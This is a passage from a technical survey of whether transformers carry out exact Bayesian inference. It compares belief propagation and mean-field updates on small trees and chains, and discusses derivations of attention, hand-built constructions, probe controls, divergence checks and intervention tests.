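Evidence travels one edge per round, so variables near the evidence reach their final estimates first. Each variable's estimate changes once, to its exact value. The number of layers also limits how far evidence can travel, so a three-layer network that worked this way would leave the estimate for $X_1$ at 0.5 no matter how long it was trained.

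If the messages start at the values they would have without any evidence, the estimate after *t* rounds on any tree is the exact posterior given only the evidence within *t* edges. This predicts a specific number for every variable at every layer, which is a much stricter prediction than "nearer variables first". If the messages start at (1, 1), as above, prior information also has to be passed along the edges, which is why B in the short chain starts at 0.5 and not at its prior of 0.26.

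Belief propagation also predicts some readings that would otherwise look like mistakes. Suppose we observe $X_1 = 1$ and $X_5 = 0$ in the five-variable chain. $X_2$ is one edge from $X_1$ and three from $X_5$, so its estimate should be 0.9 after rounds 1 and 2, then fall to 0.744 in round 3, when the contrary evidence from $X_5$ arrives. A network that just became more confident with depth would not produce that fall. The order in which variables become readable is weaker evidence. In the first example, the posterior is 0.9 for $X_4$ and 0.705 for $X_1$, so a probe could read $X_4$ more easily at every layer even if the network computed all four posteriors at once.

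If the text mentions A before it gives the value of C, no layer of a left-to-right model can send evidence about C back to A's position. The updated estimate of A could only be at C's position or later, so one has to look for it there. The constructions below avoid this complication because they use transformers whose attention covers the whole sequence.

### A rival that looks more like attention

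*Mean-field inference* is another message-passing algorithm. It approximates the joint distribution by one in which all the variables are independent, and repeatedly adjusts each variable's distribution $Q_i$ to fit the current distributions of its neighbours. For factors $\phi_i$ on single variables and $\psi_{ij}$ on pairs, the update is

$$Q_i(x_i) \;\propto\; \phi_i(x_i)\exp\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}\sum_{x_j} Q_j(x_j)\log\psi_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\Big),$$

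where $N(i)$ now means the neighbouring variables. There are two differences from belief propagation. The update averages the logarithm of the factor, whereas belief propagation sums the factor itself. And each variable sends all its neighbours the same thing, its whole current distribution, including whatever came from the recipient.

Here is what both algorithms do to the chain A → B → C after C = 1, with all updates in a round made at once:

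| After round | A, belief propagation | A, mean-field | B, belief propagation | B, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.484 | 0.416 |
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.148 | 0.484 | 0.416 |
| 3 | 0.349 | 0.148 | 0.484 | 0.362 |
| 4 | 0.349 | 0.120 | 0.484 | 0.362 |
| Limit | 0.349 | 0.100 | 0.484 | 0.315 |

Mean-field moves A in the wrong direction and keeps moving it, because A and B reinforce each other's lean towards 0. In the five-variable chain with $X_5 = 1$, it moves $X_4$ to the correct 0.9 in the first round, but then to 0.977 in the third, when the update from $X_3$ includes evidence that originally came from $X_4$. Variables nearer the evidence still move first, so mean-field and belief propagation can be distinguished by the values they produce but not by the order in which variables move.

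The mean-field update is the easier of the two to match with attention. *Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) derives something close to a transformer from a model of grammar. That model gives each word *i* a hidden label $Z_i$ and a second hidden variable $H_i$ for which other word it depends on. A table *T* scores how well each pair of labels fits together when one word depends on the other. The mean-field update for $H_i$ scores every other word *j* by averaging *T* over the current label distributions of both words, then applies a softmax to the scores. The resulting probabilities correspond to the attention weights.

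The match becomes explicit once *T* is split into a product $UV^\top$. If the rows of $Q_z$ are the words' label distributions, then $Q_zU$ supplies the queries and $Q_zV$ supplies both the keys and the values, and the update contains

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(Q_zU)(Q_zV)^\top}{\lambda}\right)Q_zV,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale of the scores. This is ordinary attention except that a word can't depend on itself. To get this form, Wu and Tu assume that *T* is symmetric. Several such tables side by side correspond to several attention heads.

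The rest of Wu and Tu's basic model resembles a transformer less closely. It has no feed-forward network, uses the same weights in every iteration, and uses one matrix for both keys and values where a transformer has two. Instead of residual connections, it adds each word's original scores back in at every step. Wu and Tu also had to change the order of the updates. The dependency variables began uniform, so when everything updated at once, the labels of all the words had almost the same distribution after one iteration. They fixed this by updating the dependencies first and the labels second.

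Their model performed competitively with transformers on small and medium-sized datasets. This shows that an architecture built from mean-field updates can learn, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary transformer performs those updates.

### Deriving attention from belief propagation

Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, derives attention from a version of belief propagation called max-product, which replaces the sums in the message equations with maxima. The derivation assumes that factors on pairs of variables are a good enough approximation, and then proceeds as follows:

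1. Each position stores only the value that maximises its current belief.
2. The logarithm of the belief is a sum of log messages, so Fu approximates each log message by a parabola around its own peak.
3. The maximum of a sum of parabolas is the average of their peaks, weighted by how sharply each one curves.
4. If the curvature is the same in every direction, each weight is a single number. Fu sets the weight for sender *j* and recipient *i* equal to $\exp(q_i^\top k_j)$, from the recipient's query and the sender's key.
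5. Fu sets the peak of the message from *j* equal to the value vector $W_V z_j$, where $z_j$ is what position *j* stores.

The result is the attention formula, but steps 4 and 5 are identifications, and the derivation does not guarantee that a trained network satisfies them. Step 5 also makes the message independent of its recipient, because the value vector depends on *j* alone. In the message equation that Fu starts from, the message from *j* to *i* leaves out what *i* sent to *j*, so *j* sends different messages to different neighbours. The attention weight depends on both positions, but it can only scale the same message. In the short chain, an error of this kind changed 0.349 to 0.192.

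Even without that problem, max-product would predict different readings, because it finds the most probable combination of values instead of the marginals. With C = 1, the best combination that includes A = 1 has probability 0.144, and the best that includes A = 0 has 0.216. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give A = 1 a score of 0.4, whereas its marginal is 0.349. A network that stored only the maximising value, as in step 1, would not contain even that score. A readout that recovered a calibrated 0.349 would therefore count against this account.

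Fu grouped the words of movie reviews and social media posts by the similarity of their last-layer vectors, and found that the words in compounds such as "like-minded" and "cleaned up" mostly group together immediately. These experiments don't test the messages, and many accounts of what transformers do would predict the result.

*Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) describes inference as repeatedly reducing conflicts between the parts of a probabilistic model, and proves that one such step, with suitable settings, also gives the attention formula. The same matrix products therefore have at least three probabilistic descriptions, so deriving the formula from one of them can't establish which algorithm a particular network runs.

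### Fitting the algorithm into a transformer

Another approach is to pick an inference problem and set the weights by hand to solve it. This shows that the architecture can solve the problem, and how many layers and dimensions are sufficient.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues did this for their tree-structured sequences. A symbol at the root produces two children, each child produces two more, and after $\ell$ generations there are $2^\ell$ symbols, which form the sequence. The transformer receives all but one of these symbols and has to output a probability for each possible value of the missing one. Each symbol has $q$ possible values, and $M_{abc}$ is the probability that a parent with value $a$ has children $b$ and $c$.

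Belief propagation would normally solve this with an upward pass through the tree, which collects evidence from the visible symbols, and a downward pass, which carries it to the missing one. That takes about $2\ell$ layers. The construction needs only $\ell$ because it removes the downward pass.

In the short chain, one can find the probability of C = 1 before any observation by starting at A and working down, as before, through 0.26 for B to 0.43 for C. One can also start at C and work up. The distribution of the variable above is not yet known, so one keeps a separate answer for each of its values. At B, the probability of C = 1 is 0.8 if B is 1 and 0.3 if B is 0. At A, it is 0.75 if A is 1 and 0.35 if A is 0. Weighting these by A's distribution gives 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.43. The upward pass requires storing a table, while the downward pass requires only a list.

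In the tree, the missing symbol keeps a table $R_m(a,b)$. Up to rescaling, it is the probability that the missing symbol is *b* and that the visible symbols under its ancestor at height *m* are as they are, if that ancestor has value *a*. Let $u_m(c)$ be the upward message from the ancestor's sibling. In simplified notation, and for a left-hand child, one layer computes

$$R_{m+1}(a',b) = \sum_{a,c} M_{a'ac}\,u_m(c)\,R_m(a,b),$$

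and at the root, a sum over *a* weighted by the root's probabilities gives the answer.

Each token needs $q^2$ numbers for the table, *q* for the upward message of its own ancestor, *q* for that of the ancestor's sibling, and $\ell$ for its position in the tree, or

$$d = q(q+2)+\ell.$$

The experiments used four symbols and four generations, so *d* is 28. The networks that Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained had 128 dimensions, so they were large enough.

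Attention in this construction depends only on position. Each token carries the left and right turns that lead to it from the root, coded as +1 and −1. The query and key weights raise the attention score between two tokens for turns they share above the current level and lower it for a shared turn at that level. With large weights, the softmax selects exactly the tokens under the neighbouring branch, so a token never receives its own branch's evidence back, as belief propagation requires.

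The feed-forward network then has to multiply numbers, which its matrices can't do directly. It can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\right]$$

if its units compute squares. Ordinary units, which replace negative inputs with zero, can approximate a square by straight segments. The construction is exact with squares and approximate without them, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues say that they don't offer it as an exact explanation of what their trained networks compute.

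The construction also changes what a readout should show. In the tree with 16 symbols, the other 15 are visible. How many of them have affected the estimate of the missing symbol depends on the version of the algorithm:

| Version | Visible symbols that affect the estimate |
|---|---|
| All variables send in every round | 1 after round 1, 3 after round 3, 7 after round 5, 15 after round 7 |
| One pass up, then one pass down | None until the last step, then all 15 |
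| Table construction | 1 after layer 1, 3 after layer 2, 7 after layer 3, 15 after layer 4 |

All three end with the same exact probabilities. A readout that stayed at the prior until the last layer would fit the second version and rule out the other two. So "one edge per layer" is a prediction of one schedule, not of belief propagation in general. Transformers aren't generally limited to that reach either, because attention can connect distant positions directly. The table construction, for example, brings in evidence from seven links away in four layers.

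#### When the tree is unknown

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) studied a harder problem. They generated sentences from a *probabilistic context-free grammar*, a set of rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. The tree differs from sentence to sentence, and the network sees only the words.

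The exact method here is the *inside-outside algorithm*. For every stretch of words and every grammatical category, the inside probability is the probability that the category produces exactly those words. The outside probability covers the rest of the sentence, and the product of the two gives the probability that the category spans that stretch. Computing the inside and outside probabilities corresponds to the upward and downward passes, except that these computations cover every possible tree at once.

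In Zhao and colleagues' constructions, each layer first computes inside probabilities for stretches of words of a single length, starting with the shortest, because the probabilities for a long stretch depend on those for the shorter ones within it. Later layers compute the outside probabilities, from the longest stretches to the shortest. For sentences of up to *L* words and a grammar with *N* categories, the more compact of the two exact constructions needs $2L-1$ layers, *N* attention heads per layer and $2NL+1$ dimensions. It also replaces the softmax in attention with a function that sets negative scores to zero.

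For a grammar of English learned from a standard collection of parsed newspaper text, *N* is about 1,600 and the average sentence has about 25 words. The approximate version keeps only the most common categories and compresses what remains. BERT, a well-known 2018 language model that fills in missing words, is much smaller than the exact construction:

| | Layers | Heads per layer | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
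| Exact construction | about 50 | 1,600 | about 80,000 |
| Approximate construction | about 50 | 15 | about 1,000 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

The approximation loses fairly little accuracy. The exact algorithm scored 78.8 and the compressed version 71.3 on a 0-to-100 measure of how many phrases in a parse are right, averaged over sentences. Compression brings the number of heads and dimensions close to BERT's, but not the number of layers. A 12-layer network that handles 25-word sentences can't be running this construction with one phrase length per layer, though it could be approximating the same probabilities another way.

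On a sequence of 16 symbols, this method would take 31 layers, compared with four for Garnier-Brun and colleagues' method. Most of the difference arises because their method uses a tree that is known in advance. The depth of a balanced binary tree grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the branch each token attends to next can be fixed from the start. The predicted number of layers therefore depends on what the network has to work out as well as on the algorithm.

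### Is every transformer already doing belief propagation?

A far broader claim than any of these is that a transformer with any weights performs weighted belief propagation on a graph with loops, as long as its feed-forward units use the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into a probability. If this claim applied to the variables in the data, experiments on trained networks would be unnecessary.

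The argument builds the graph from the network itself. Each token position is a variable, a number stored there is its belief, the attention weights are the edges, and the feed-forward weights are the factors. One round of belief propagation on this graph then means collecting the numbers with the attention weights and updating them with the feed-forward weights, which is how the layer is already defined. The theorem is therefore true by definition, and it would remain true if the calculation had nothing to do with any probability in the data.

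A network with random weights might read C = 1 and give A = 1 a probability of 0.6. According to the theorem, it has performed a round of belief propagation on its own graph. After training, the same network might give 0.349, and the theorem applies in the same way. The theorem doesn't explain what training changed, or why 0.349 is right and 0.6 is wrong. It also doesn't predict the readout of A at layer 3, since A needn't be one of the variables in the network's graph.

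Attention weights depend on the input and differ between layers, so each layer would perform one round of belief propagation on a different graph. Belief propagation is guaranteed to give exact marginals on a tree only when the rounds are repeated on the same tree.

Choosing weights so that a sigmoid layer performs a round of belief propagation on a graph fixed in advance is a separate matter, and a more useful one. If two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ about a yes/no variable are each rescaled to sum to one, the correct combination is

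$$\frac{m_0m_1}{m_0m_1+(1-m_0)(1-m_1)} = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(m_0)+\operatorname{logit}(m_1)\big),$$

where σ is the sigmoid and logit(*m*) is log(*m*/(1 − *m*)). A network that stores log-odds can do this easily, because adding is what the residual stream does anyway. For B in the short chain, the messages are 0.26 from A and 0.8/1.1 = 0.727 from C, and the formula gives 0.484, as it should.

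However, the formula combines messages, not the neighbours' estimates. A's estimate is 0.2, and C's is 1 because C is observed. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives B a probability of 1. The network has to apply the factors first, turning 0.2 into 0.26 and 1 into 0.727, and leave out whatever came from B. A construction that supplies these steps shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

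Exact answers also don't require one particular set of weights. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every attention score the same, so two networks with different weights can give the same output for every input. Networks that give the same answers can also differ more than this. For example, the lookup table gives the right probabilities for C without any entry for B.

A theorem about inference in transformers is more informative when some weights fail to meet its conditions. Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, proves that a transformer performs exact Bayesian inference when its internal updates satisfy a stated condition on joint distributions. Random weights would generally not meet such a condition, so only measurements on a trained network can show whether it does. The table construction can be tested similarly by probing layer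 2, where it requires each token to hold a particular message about a particular ancestor.

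## What would show that a transformer performs the same inference?

One could make three claims about a trained transformer. The weakest is that its outputs match the exact probabilities. A stronger claim is that the estimates in its layers also match the intermediate values of an exact algorithm. The strongest is that the network runs that algorithm, so that changing one internal estimate changes the later ones by the same amount as it would in the algorithm. Each claim needs its own evidence, because even a lookup table can produce perfect outputs.

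### A six-variable tree and its exact answer

This tree is small enough to check by hand:

```
A         C
 \       /
  U --- V
 /       \
B         D
```

Each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neighbours have the same value with probability 0.9. The transformer receives A, B and C and has to output a probability for D. U and V never appear in the data.

Suppose A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. The probability that A and B are both 1 is 0.81 if U = 1 and 0.01 if U = 0. Summing over U gives V = 1 a weight of (0.81 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.073 and V = 0 a weight of (0.81 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) × 0.9 = 0.081. So the probability of V = 1 is 0.073/0.154 = 0.474, and the probability of D = 1 is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.474 = 0.479.

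The right exact algorithm depends on the graph. For *n* variables with *k* values each:

| Algorithm | Suitable for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Any small set of variables | $k^n$ |
| Forward algorithm | A sequence with one hidden state per step | $nk^2$ |
| Belief propagation | Trees whose factors join two variables | $nk^2$ |
| Junction tree | Graphs with loops but small treewidth *w* | $nk^{w+1}$ |

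The forward algorithm keeps a distribution over the current hidden state. At each step it multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observed symbol given that state, rescales the distribution, and applies the probabilities of moving to each next state. The junction tree algorithm puts variables into overlapping groups that form a tree, then passes messages between the groups. The *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest group, under the grouping that makes this size as small as possible.

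Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *In-Context Graphical Inference*, computed exact marginals with junction trees up to treewidth 15. At that treewidth, the largest table for yes/no variables has $2^{16}$ = 65,536 entries. For larger treewidths they estimated the marginals by sampling. These estimates have errors, so comparing a transformer with them can't show that it matches exact inference more closely than the size of those errors.

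The joint probability table for the six-variable tree has only 64 rows, so one should compute the exact answer both by enumeration and by belief propagation. If the two results disagree, at least one of the programs has a bug.

### Decisions to make before training

With A, B and C observed, there are only eight possible inputs, which a network could easily memorise. To prevent this, we can vary the five agreement probabilities and include them in the input. If each can take nine values from 0.55 to 0.95, there are $9^5 \times 8$ = 472,392 possible inputs, and we can keep some of them out of training.

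Holding out a whole kind of case is a better test than holding out random combinations, which will each have close neighbours in the training data. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained tiny two-layer networks on groups of three symbols in random order. Each group had one "parent" and two "children" that each matched the parent with a fixed probability. The groups came from three separate alphabets, and in one alphabet they never trained the network to predict the parent after both children. The network could get those predictions right only by applying a rule for combining evidence that it had learned from the other alphabets. Its average KL divergence on those predictions was about ten times its overall average, but still far below a random baseline.

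The readout also has to be fixed in advance. With 12 layers and six positions, there are 72 places to put a probe, and the best score among them will overstate how good that probe is. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a study of small transformers trained on hidden Markov models, used 60% of the analysis sequences to fit the probes, 20% for selection and 20% for the final scores. Abdullah X fixed the procedure before the final runs, but after some exploration and without registering it publicly.

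### What the usual measures miss

For the tree, the test has to compare the network's whole output distribution with the exact one. The exact probability of D = 1 is 0.479, so a network that output 0.01 would still have the same most likely answer. Comparing entropies would not catch an output of 0.521, which has the same entropy as the exact answer.

Averages can hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose a network matches exact inference on 99% of inputs, but on the other 1% it gives an event a probability of 0.5 when the exact value is 0.99. The KL divergence is 0.92 bits on each of those inputs but only 0.009 bits on average. An experimenter should therefore also report the largest errors and a separate average for rare inputs.

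The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. If the exact probability of an event is 0.1 and the network gives it 0.0001, the divergence is 0.86 bits with the exact distribution first and 0.15 bits with the network's first. Putting the exact distribution first gives the network's extra training loss relative to exact inference, and it heavily penalises a network for nearly ruling out something that can happen. Putting the network's distribution first penalises it for giving probability to something that can't happen.

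Agarwal and colleagues put the network's distribution first in the divergence. In one of their tasks, the network must learn a hidden one-to-one pairing of symbols, so the exact posterior gives zero probability to every symbol that already has a partner. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so strictly speaking the divergence is infinite. Their reported value of 0.00082 nats must come from smoothing, using the opposite order, or leaving out the impossible symbols.

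Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance δ to $\sqrt{D/2}$ for a KL divergence of *D* nats, is a quick check on such figures. It holds for either order of the two distributions, and also for averages over many predictions. The square root is a concave function, so the average of $\sqrt{D/2}$ can't exceed the square root of the average of *D*/2, and therefore

$$\overline{\delta} \le \overline{\sqrt{D/2}} \le \sqrt{\overline{D}/2}.$$

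For the pairing task, an average divergence of 0.00082 allows a total variation distance of at most 0.020, but the reported distance is 0.027. Some papers, including *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015), define total variation without the factor of one half, which doubles the limit. That definition would explain the pairing result but not the hidden-state result, where the doubled limit is only 0.015 and the reported distance is 0.018.

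*On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* explains that a small total variation distance doesn't in general imply a small KL divergence. If the exact probability of an event is 0.001 and a network gives it zero, the total variation distance is 0.001, but the KL divergence with the exact distribution as its first argument is infinite.

### Do the outputs agree where other methods fail?

A close match on outputs is only informative if simpler methods would have done worse. One plausible shortcut for the tree is to treat A, B and C as separate pieces of evidence about D. C is two links from D and has the same value with probability 0.82. A and B are three links away and each agree with D with probability 0.756. Multiplying the odds for A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 gives

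$$\left(\frac{0.756}{0.244}\right)^2 \times \frac{0.18}{0.82} = 2.11,$$

or a probability of 0.678. The exact answer is 0.479. The shortcut fails because A and B both affect D through U, so the second observation partly repeats the first.

If A = 1 and B = 0 instead, the two observations cancel, and both methods give 0.18. A thousand such test cases would be no evidence that the network avoids the shortcut. The experimenter should choose test inputs on which the candidate methods disagree, even if the generating process rarely produces them. Garnier-Brun and colleagues use this idea when they compare their networks with versions of belief propagation that assume the wrong structure.

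For sequences, the natural alternative to exact inference is a predictor that uses only recent symbols. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six pretrained language models sequences of 20,000 symbols from hidden Markov models. On their four main example processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that remembers only the last 4 to 11 symbols. They acknowledge that this accuracy alone can't establish that the model tracks the hidden state.

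The simplest alternative to inference is to ignore the context and always predict the average symbol frequencies, and it is easy to forget to check for this. Abdullah X stopped training once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible loss, and describes all 15 networks as near-optimal. But in his hardest setting, the hidden states produce the visible symbols with very similar probabilities. Even a predictor that knew the hidden state would beat one that used only the average frequencies by only about 0.019 nats, based on his published probabilities. A network that learned just those frequencies would therefore have met his criterion. His finding that state-like structure disappears in this setting may be a result of stopping training too soon.

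### Do the intermediate estimates agree?

For the tree, suppose the transformer receives one token per variable, with a question mark for U, V and D, and attention covers all positions. The next table gives the predicted probability that each variable is 1 when A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, with all messages in a round sent at once. "BP" is belief propagation and "MF" is mean-field inference.

| After round | U, BP | V, BP | D, BP | V, MF | D, MF |
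|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.988 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.180 | 0.487 | 0.147 |
| 3 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.137 | 0.485 |
| 4 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.470 | 0.168 |

Under belief propagation, D's estimate should fall to 0.18 when the evidence from C arrives, then return to 0.479 when the evidence from A and B arrives. This pattern would be hard to produce by accident. After round 3, the two algorithms give almost the same value for D but very different values for V. So if the network had only three layers, its output on this input would be almost the same under either algorithm, but a good readout of V could distinguish them.

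A round doesn't have to take exactly one layer. The network may need a layer or two just to process the agreement probabilities, so the test should allow for delays but still require the values to appear in the right order.

Choosing a probe is harder. If we train a separate probe at every layer to output the exact posterior of D, it may output 0.479 as soon as A, B and C are all available at that position, because the probe can combine them itself. We would then never see the intermediate value of 0.18. Training a probe at each layer to output 0.18 wouldn't help either, since that value depends only on C. A better approach is to train one probe for each variable at the last layer and apply it unchanged to earlier layers. However, this will fail, as the logit lens sometimes does, if the network encodes its estimates differently at different depths.

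#### Controls for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed also testing probes on a *control task*, in which each word is assigned a random label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its high accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorise.

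Each random label depends only on the word, so a vector that identifies the word helps a probe predict the label. This violates the method's assumption that the network's vectors contain nothing that helps with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting scored 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in that study, although other tests there suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution but does not prove that the information is absent.

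The random labels should depend on whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to check whether its probes detect only how far along the chain of thought a vector came from. One gives all vectors from the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version. These controls would also have identified the probes in Sosis's experiments that had learned to recognise the sentence number.

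An untrained network with the same architecture is an even simpler control, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends for interpretability methods in general. In Abdullah X's easiest setting, a linear probe on the trained networks explained 92.5% of the variance in the exact posterior over hidden states. But the probe did almost as well on untrained networks, where its KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.032, compared with 0.029 on the trained ones. A probe that saw only the last four symbols did slightly better than both, at 0.027. The information the probes used was in the recent symbols, which even a network with random weights passes along.

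Another control checks whether the probe is just reading the network's next-symbol prediction. Balcells and colleagues note that in one of their families of processes, the posterior is a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so no linear probe could tell the two apart. They also included families where it isn't. In two of those, the posterior was easier to read from the activations than from the exact next-symbol probabilities, so the activations must contain more than those probabilities.

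### Does changing one estimate change the others correctly?

An intervention can test whether the network uses an estimate. Researchers change the estimate inside the network, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compare the results. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies this method to a proposed algorithm for how language models track what story characters believe.

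In the tree, D depends on the evidence only through V, so after each round of belief propagation

$$P(D{=}1) = 0.1 + 0.8\,P(V{=}1),$$

where the probability of V comes from the round before. Suppose we run the network on the same input but with C = 1, and copy V's vector after round 2 into the original run. V's estimate jumps from 0.474 to 0.986, so D's estimate should become 0.889 in round 3.

Copying V's vector after round 1 should raise D's estimate to 0.82 in round 2. The estimate should then return to 0.479 in round 3, because C is still 0 in the original run and sends its message again. If the network instead adds each piece of evidence once and keeps the total, the change should last, and D's estimate should end at 0.889. Either result would be compatible with some version of belief propagation.

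The same intervention tests whether variables leave out of their messages what they received from the recipient. After the copy, U's estimate should rise briefly to 0.997, but V's estimate should still be 0.474 in round 3, because U doesn't send V's message back. In a faulty algorithm that sends back the full estimate, V's estimate would be 0.752 after the copy and 0.177 without it.

Mohammadpour and Franke ran a real test of this kind. After the attention layer, they shifted the network's vector along the direction that encoded its estimate of the parent, having seen one child. If Λ is the log-odds of a variable and *p* is the probability that a child matches its parent, Bayes' theorem requires

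$$\tanh\left(\frac{\Lambda_{\text{other child}}}{2}\right) = (2p-1)\tanh\left(\frac{\Lambda_{\text{parent}}}{2}\right).$$

Since tanh(Λ/2) equals twice the probability minus one, this is the same as the relation between V and D when *p* = 0.9. The predictions for the parent and the other child moved together almost exactly according to the formula. This result is much more specific than a change in the output, which random damage to the vector would also cause.

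Two children that agree should give twice the log-odds of one, as when A and B together raise U from 0.9 to 0.988. However, the networks did not use the textbook method to get there. Attention averaged the two pieces of evidence instead of adding them, so the direction that encoded the parent had about the same value after one child as after two. The log-odds doubled mainly in the rescaling step before the output, which enlarged the vector more after two children because the vector was shorter. On the held-out cases, Mohammadpour and Franke found that the vector shrank only 67% as much as usual and the log-odds fell short of double. A readout taken just after attention would have given the wrong posterior, even though the network's final answer was nearly right.

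Interventions need controls too. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, then replaced the network's estimate of one agent's hidden state with an estimate from a different sequence. Compared with an edit that had no effect, the replacement closed about 98% of the gap to the exact prediction for the new estimate, but they report that the method didn't work for every process they tried. Balcells and colleagues found that inserting a chosen posterior into pretrained language models moved the predictions towards those matching that posterior, while inserting a random posterior did not.

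A model may use an estimate even if changing it at one layer has no effect. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a model whose estimates of a user's preferences were still readable in its upper layers, where changing them no longer affected its recommendations, presumably because the model had already used them in lower layers. On the tree, one would therefore have to change V's estimate at every layer in turn before concluding that D doesn't depend on it.

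If D's output were 0.678 instead of 0.479, exact inference of any kind would be ruled out. If D's estimate went straight from 0.5 to 0.479, that would count against belief propagation with all messages sent at once, but a version that makes one pass up the tree and one pass down could still fit. The strongest evidence against belief propagation would be if D's output stayed at the correct value of 0.479 however one changed V's estimate, at any layer and in every position where a probe could find it. The network would then have a route from A, B and C to D that doesn't go through V, which belief propagation on this tree doesn't have.

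## Do transformers track the exact posterior in sequences with known rules?

Small transformers trained on sequences with known random rules can output nearly exact probabilities, and a linear probe can often recover the exact posterior over the hidden state from their activations. But where researchers have worked out the intermediate steps, those steps differ from the textbook algorithm's.

### The forward algorithm in two steps

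Most of these experiments use a *hidden Markov model*, in which an observer sees a sequence of symbols but not the states that produce them. At each step, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state, then emits a symbol with probabilities that depend only on the new state.

The *Mess3* process has three states and three symbols, a, b and c. The most likely symbol is a in state 1, b in state 2 and c in state 3. The process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x* and otherwise stays in its current state. Each state emits its most likely symbol with probability α and each of the others with probability (1 − α)/2. If *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70% of the time, and each state emits its most likely symbol 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time.

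The *belief state* is the posterior over the hidden state, given the symbols so far. Write $T_{ij}$ for the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and $e_j(z)$ for the probability that state *j* emits symbol *z*. The forward algorithm computes the new belief state $b_t$ from the previous one:

$$b_t(j) = \frac{e_j(z_t)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}}{\sum_k e_k(z_t)\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ik}}.$$

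Suppose the observer sees a and then b:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any symbol | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After a | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After the state moves again | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| After b | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The last row comes from multiplying the row above it by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, each state's probability of emitting b. The products are 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052, which add up to 0.304. Dividing each product by that total gives the belief state. The total is also the probability the observer should have given to b before seeing it, so tracking the belief state yields the right next-symbol probabilities.

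The forward algorithm is belief propagation on a chain, using only the left-to-right messages. Each update needs the result of the previous one. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and has a fixed number of layers, so it can't use one layer per update when the sequence needs more updates than the network has layers.

### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) began the search for belief states in transformers with *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a four-layer network, with one attention head per layer and 64-dimensional vectors, on Mess3 sequences ten symbols long. They set *x* to 0.05 and α to 0.85, so the hidden state rarely changed and usually emitted its preferred symbol.

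Each belief state consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it has two degrees of freedom and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty about one state. From any point, the three possible next symbols lead to three new points. The set of all reachable points is therefore a fractal, made up of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each of which is made up of three smaller copies.

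Shai and colleagues recorded the network's final-layer vectors for all possible inputs and fitted one linear map from the 64 numbers in each vector to the three exact probabilities. The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture or the random starting weights. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every vector to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the regression can't produce a fractal from vectors unrelated to the belief states.

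Mess3 is an easy test in one respect, because its belief state can be calculated from the correct next-symbol probabilities. For example, when *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the probability that the next symbol is *a* equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of state 1. Any network with the right outputs must therefore encode the belief state in some form at its last layer, whatever algorithm it runs.

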